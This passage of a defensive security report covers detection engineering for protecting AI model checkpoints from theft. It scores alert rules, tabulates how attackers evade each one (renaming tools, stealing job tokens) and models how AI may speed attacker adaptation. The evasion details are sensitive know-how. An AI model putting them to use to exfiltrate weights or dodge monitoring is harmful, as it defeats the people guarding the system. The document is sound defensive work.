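A letter records where the data come from, because an attacker can bypass some sensors by working deeper in the operating system. The columns for a single machine are application (A), user mode (U) and kernel mode (K), which is the hardest to bypass.

The center's example is a rule for detecting AdFind, a tool for exploring a Windows network's directory. The rule fires only when a program file named adfind.exe runs with certain command-line arguments. The arguments score 2 because changing them means editing the tool's source code, while the file name scores 1 because anyone can rename a file. An attacker can evade the rule by changing either one, so the whole rule gets the lower score, 1U. If the rule instead checks the original name stored inside the program, its score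 rises to 2U, since the attacker would have to recompile or edit the program.

A higher score usually means more false alarms. A hash rarely matches an innocent file, but administrators also perform many of the actions that a technique requires. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, recommend three steps for managing this trade-off. The defender first finds sets of traces that appear however an attacker carries out the technique, then selects the set most specific to malicious use, and finally excludes known innocent activity, using only details that an attacker can't easily imitate.

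The score is valid only if the logs are trustworthy, so it doesn't account for an attacker who switches them off. It also leaves out the cost of collecting data and running the rule. According to Feffer, the center's coverage calculator automates the scoring with standard values for each log field.

### Rewriting an alert for checkpoint reads

Suppose a vendor supplies the example developer with a rule for T1530 that triggers when a known copying program reads a finished checkpoint. The rule identifies the program by the name in its request, which an attacker can change in seconds.

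Following the three steps, the developer first looks for a trace that every method leaves. The provider's log records a read of the checkpoint whichever method a thief uses. Alerting on every read would be unworkable, so the developer compares reads with the scheduler's job records and with approved requests from staff, and alerts only on reads that match neither.

*Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2025) has columns for operating systems and network traffic but none for cloud storage logs, so the levels in the table are set by analogy. The other figures are invented and assume 15 minutes of work per alert.

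| Rule | Closest level | How an attacker evades it | False alarms a month | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program with a known name reads the checkpoint | 1 | Changes the name | 1 | 15 minutes |
| Anything reads the checkpoint | 5 | Has to disable the log or find a copy elsewhere | 3,000 | 750 hours |
| Something reads it without a matching job or approval | 4 | Takes over a job that may read it | 60 | 15 hours |

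The third rule takes 60 times as much analyst time as the first, but an attacker can't defeat it by renaming a program. Its weak point is the exclusion. If the rule excluded jobs by name, an attacker could submit a job with an excluded name, so the rule should use the identity that the cloud provider records. An attacker who steals a running job's token would still evade the rule. The developer can limit this by adding a second alert for any job that reads more data than it needs.

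### Attackers who use ordinary tools

An attacker with a researcher's credentials can copy a checkpoint using the cloud provider's own command-line program, leaving no malware to detect and perhaps no unfamiliar program. This is an old problem. Essner's slides, using Mandiant data from 2012 and 2013, report that 46% of compromised systems had no malware on them and that every breach involved stolen credentials.

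Cyderes' *Angles of ATT&CK*, a security vendor's blog post, explains the shift to built-in tools as a response to better malware detection. Attackers found they could do the same work at lower cost and with less risk. If that's right, it is an exception to Bianco's argument, because defenders pushed attackers into new behavior that was cheaper than the old.

*Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) describes three kinds of context that help distinguish such an attacker from an administrator. Peripheral context is intelligence about threats to the company or its industry, and is most useful for activity before a break-in. Chain context is what happens before, after or alongside the action. Technique context covers who acted, what they did, when and where. For example, when someone lists the containers in a cluster (T1613), an analyst would ask whether the account is used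 for projects on that cluster, whether it was also used to request secrets, whether its owner normally works at that hour and whether the cluster is used to train the most valuable model.

Rules can combine actions in two ways. Direct correlation requires a sequence in which one action depends on another, such as obtaining a node's credentials (step 6 of the example path) and then using them to read storage (step 7). It suits a known tool or campaign. Loose correlation triggers when several ambiguous actions involve the same account or machine, in any order. It suits cases where defenders don't know the attacker's exact steps. Feffer and colleagues found that the drawbacks of enforcing a strict order often outweigh the benefits.

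*Context to Determine Intent*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, explains that most of the center's rules join only two techniques because longer chains can miss relevant activity. One frequent pair is archiving data and then exfiltrating it. Someone stealing a checkpoint may skip the archiving because the weights are already packed into large files, so the example developer can't rely on that pair.

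These rules need good logs, and collecting everything is expensive. In *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) look for the smallest set of logs that can distinguish malicious use from legitimate use. They score each source on how detailed, noisy and prompt it is, how hard it is to evade, how many versions of the behavior it records and how much context it adds. They measure cost separately because it differs between companies. The example developer's records of copies between accounts would have scored badly on promptness because they arrived only once an hour.

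### Whether AI makes techniques cheaper to change

Bianco's argument for the Pyramid of Pain depends on the time people need to learn new habits. A language model already contains descriptions of many techniques, so an attacker who uses a model may need less training. This would weaken the argument, though not equally at every level of the pyramid.

Malware that used a model to rewrite its code for each victim would have a new hash every time. This would do little further harm to hash-based detection, at the bottom level, because attackers can already change a hash by altering one bit. Such malware would be a bigger problem for rules that look for features of a particular tool.

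A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose an attacker stops work when detected, needs A days to change method, and then works unseen for D days until defenders can detect the new one. The share of time the attacker works unseen is

D / (A + D)

The numbers of days are invented.

| Case | A | D | Share of time unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool, written by people | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| New tool, attacker uses AI | 1 | 5 | 83% |
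| New tool, both sides use AI | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| New technique, learned by people | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| New technique, attacker uses AI | 10 | 30 | 75% |

Faster defenders can recover part of the loss. AI may also help the strongest groups less than the table suggests. Essner mentions attackers who replaced all their tools and infrastructure within two days, long before language models could help. With A = 2 and D = 5, they would already work unseen 71% of the time. AI may give more help to criminal groups that could not previously build new tools so quickly.

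Good evidence that attackers use AI for parts of this work includes Anthropic's study of banned accounts and the GTG-1002 campaign. According to MITRE, version 20 of ATT&CK added a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, in addition to its AI-related techniques.

These cases don't measure how quickly an attacker finds another technique after defenders block the first. To show that AI speeds this up, researchers would have to compare how long similar groups take to switch techniques with and without it. The median number of techniques per account in Anthropic's data did not rise over the year, but that figure doesn't measure switching either. The claim that AI will make the techniques at the top of the pyramid easier to change is therefore still a forecast.

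Even if the forecast is right, attackers who use AI are still limited to the routes that exist. An agent with knowledge of every technique in ATT&CK still needs an identity that can read the checkpoint and a way to move 2 TB out.

### When to review the mapping

The example developer should review each part of the mapping when something relevant to it changes, and the whole ranking twice a year. The deadlines here are suggestions.

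| Trigger | What to review | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An intrusion at another AI developer or a shared supplier | Indicators first, then the techniques and the controls against them | One day for indicators, one week for the rest |
| Public exposure of a group on the list | Rules that depend on the published details | One week, and again after six months |
| A failed test or a missed intrusion | The rule, and others that share its logs or exclusions | Before the next test |
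| A new cluster, storage system or coding tool | Routes to the checkpoint, permissions and exclusions | Before anyone uses it |
| A new version of ATT&CK | Technique list, identifiers and ranking | One month |
| Much smaller checkpoints, or services with larger outputs | Egress limits | Before release |

ATT&CK's twice-yearly releases are convenient times to re-rank. Monthly re-ranking would mostly follow the news. The developer should keep the same weights between rankings unless its choice of attackers changes, because otherwise it can't tell whether a ranking changed because of the attackers or the weights. It should also look for new AI-enabled behavior, which Sundar says the center planned to study in 2026.

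A group that goes quiet should stay on the list for at least a year, since APT1 and APT12 took six months to return to full activity. The same applies after the developer removes an intruder. Essner reports that 38% of targeted companies in 2012 remained targets after a successful cleanup.

The limits on checkpoint permissions and outbound data also work against techniques missing from the ranking. The developer should have at least one such control on every route to the weights. Then, if the ranking is outdated, some attacks won't trigger alerts, but that alone won't allow an attacker to steal the checkpoint.

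### When publishing a detection helps the attacker

APT1 replaced what Mandiant disclosed and kept the rest, so an indicator can remain useful longer if the attacker doesn't know that defenders have it. Publishing an indicator gives it to more companies but may shorten its useful life. As an example with invented figures, suppose six developers could use a privately shared indicator for 52 weeks, but the attacker would evade a published one after two. If the attacker targets 600 companies, publishing gives 600 × 2 = 1,200 company-weeks of protection, compared with 6 × 52 = 312 for private sharing. If the attacker targets only 20 AI developers, publishing gives 20 × 2 = 40 company-weeks, fewer than the 312 from private sharing.

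The hash of a malicious package is usually worth publishing at once, because keeping it secret would do little to keep it useful for longer. A distinctive mistake in an attacker's tool is better shared privately, since an attacker who learned of it could remove it with one edit. The developer can publish the logic of a rule based on behavior the technique requires, but keep the rule's thresholds and exclusions secret. While the intruder is still in the network, the developer should publish nothing that reveals what the defenders can see.

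Describing a technique can also teach it to other attackers. BAE Systems found that groups had adopted methods disclosed in reports about other groups, though it acknowledged the link is hard to prove. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing the traces a defender should look for and leaving out the commands that produced them.
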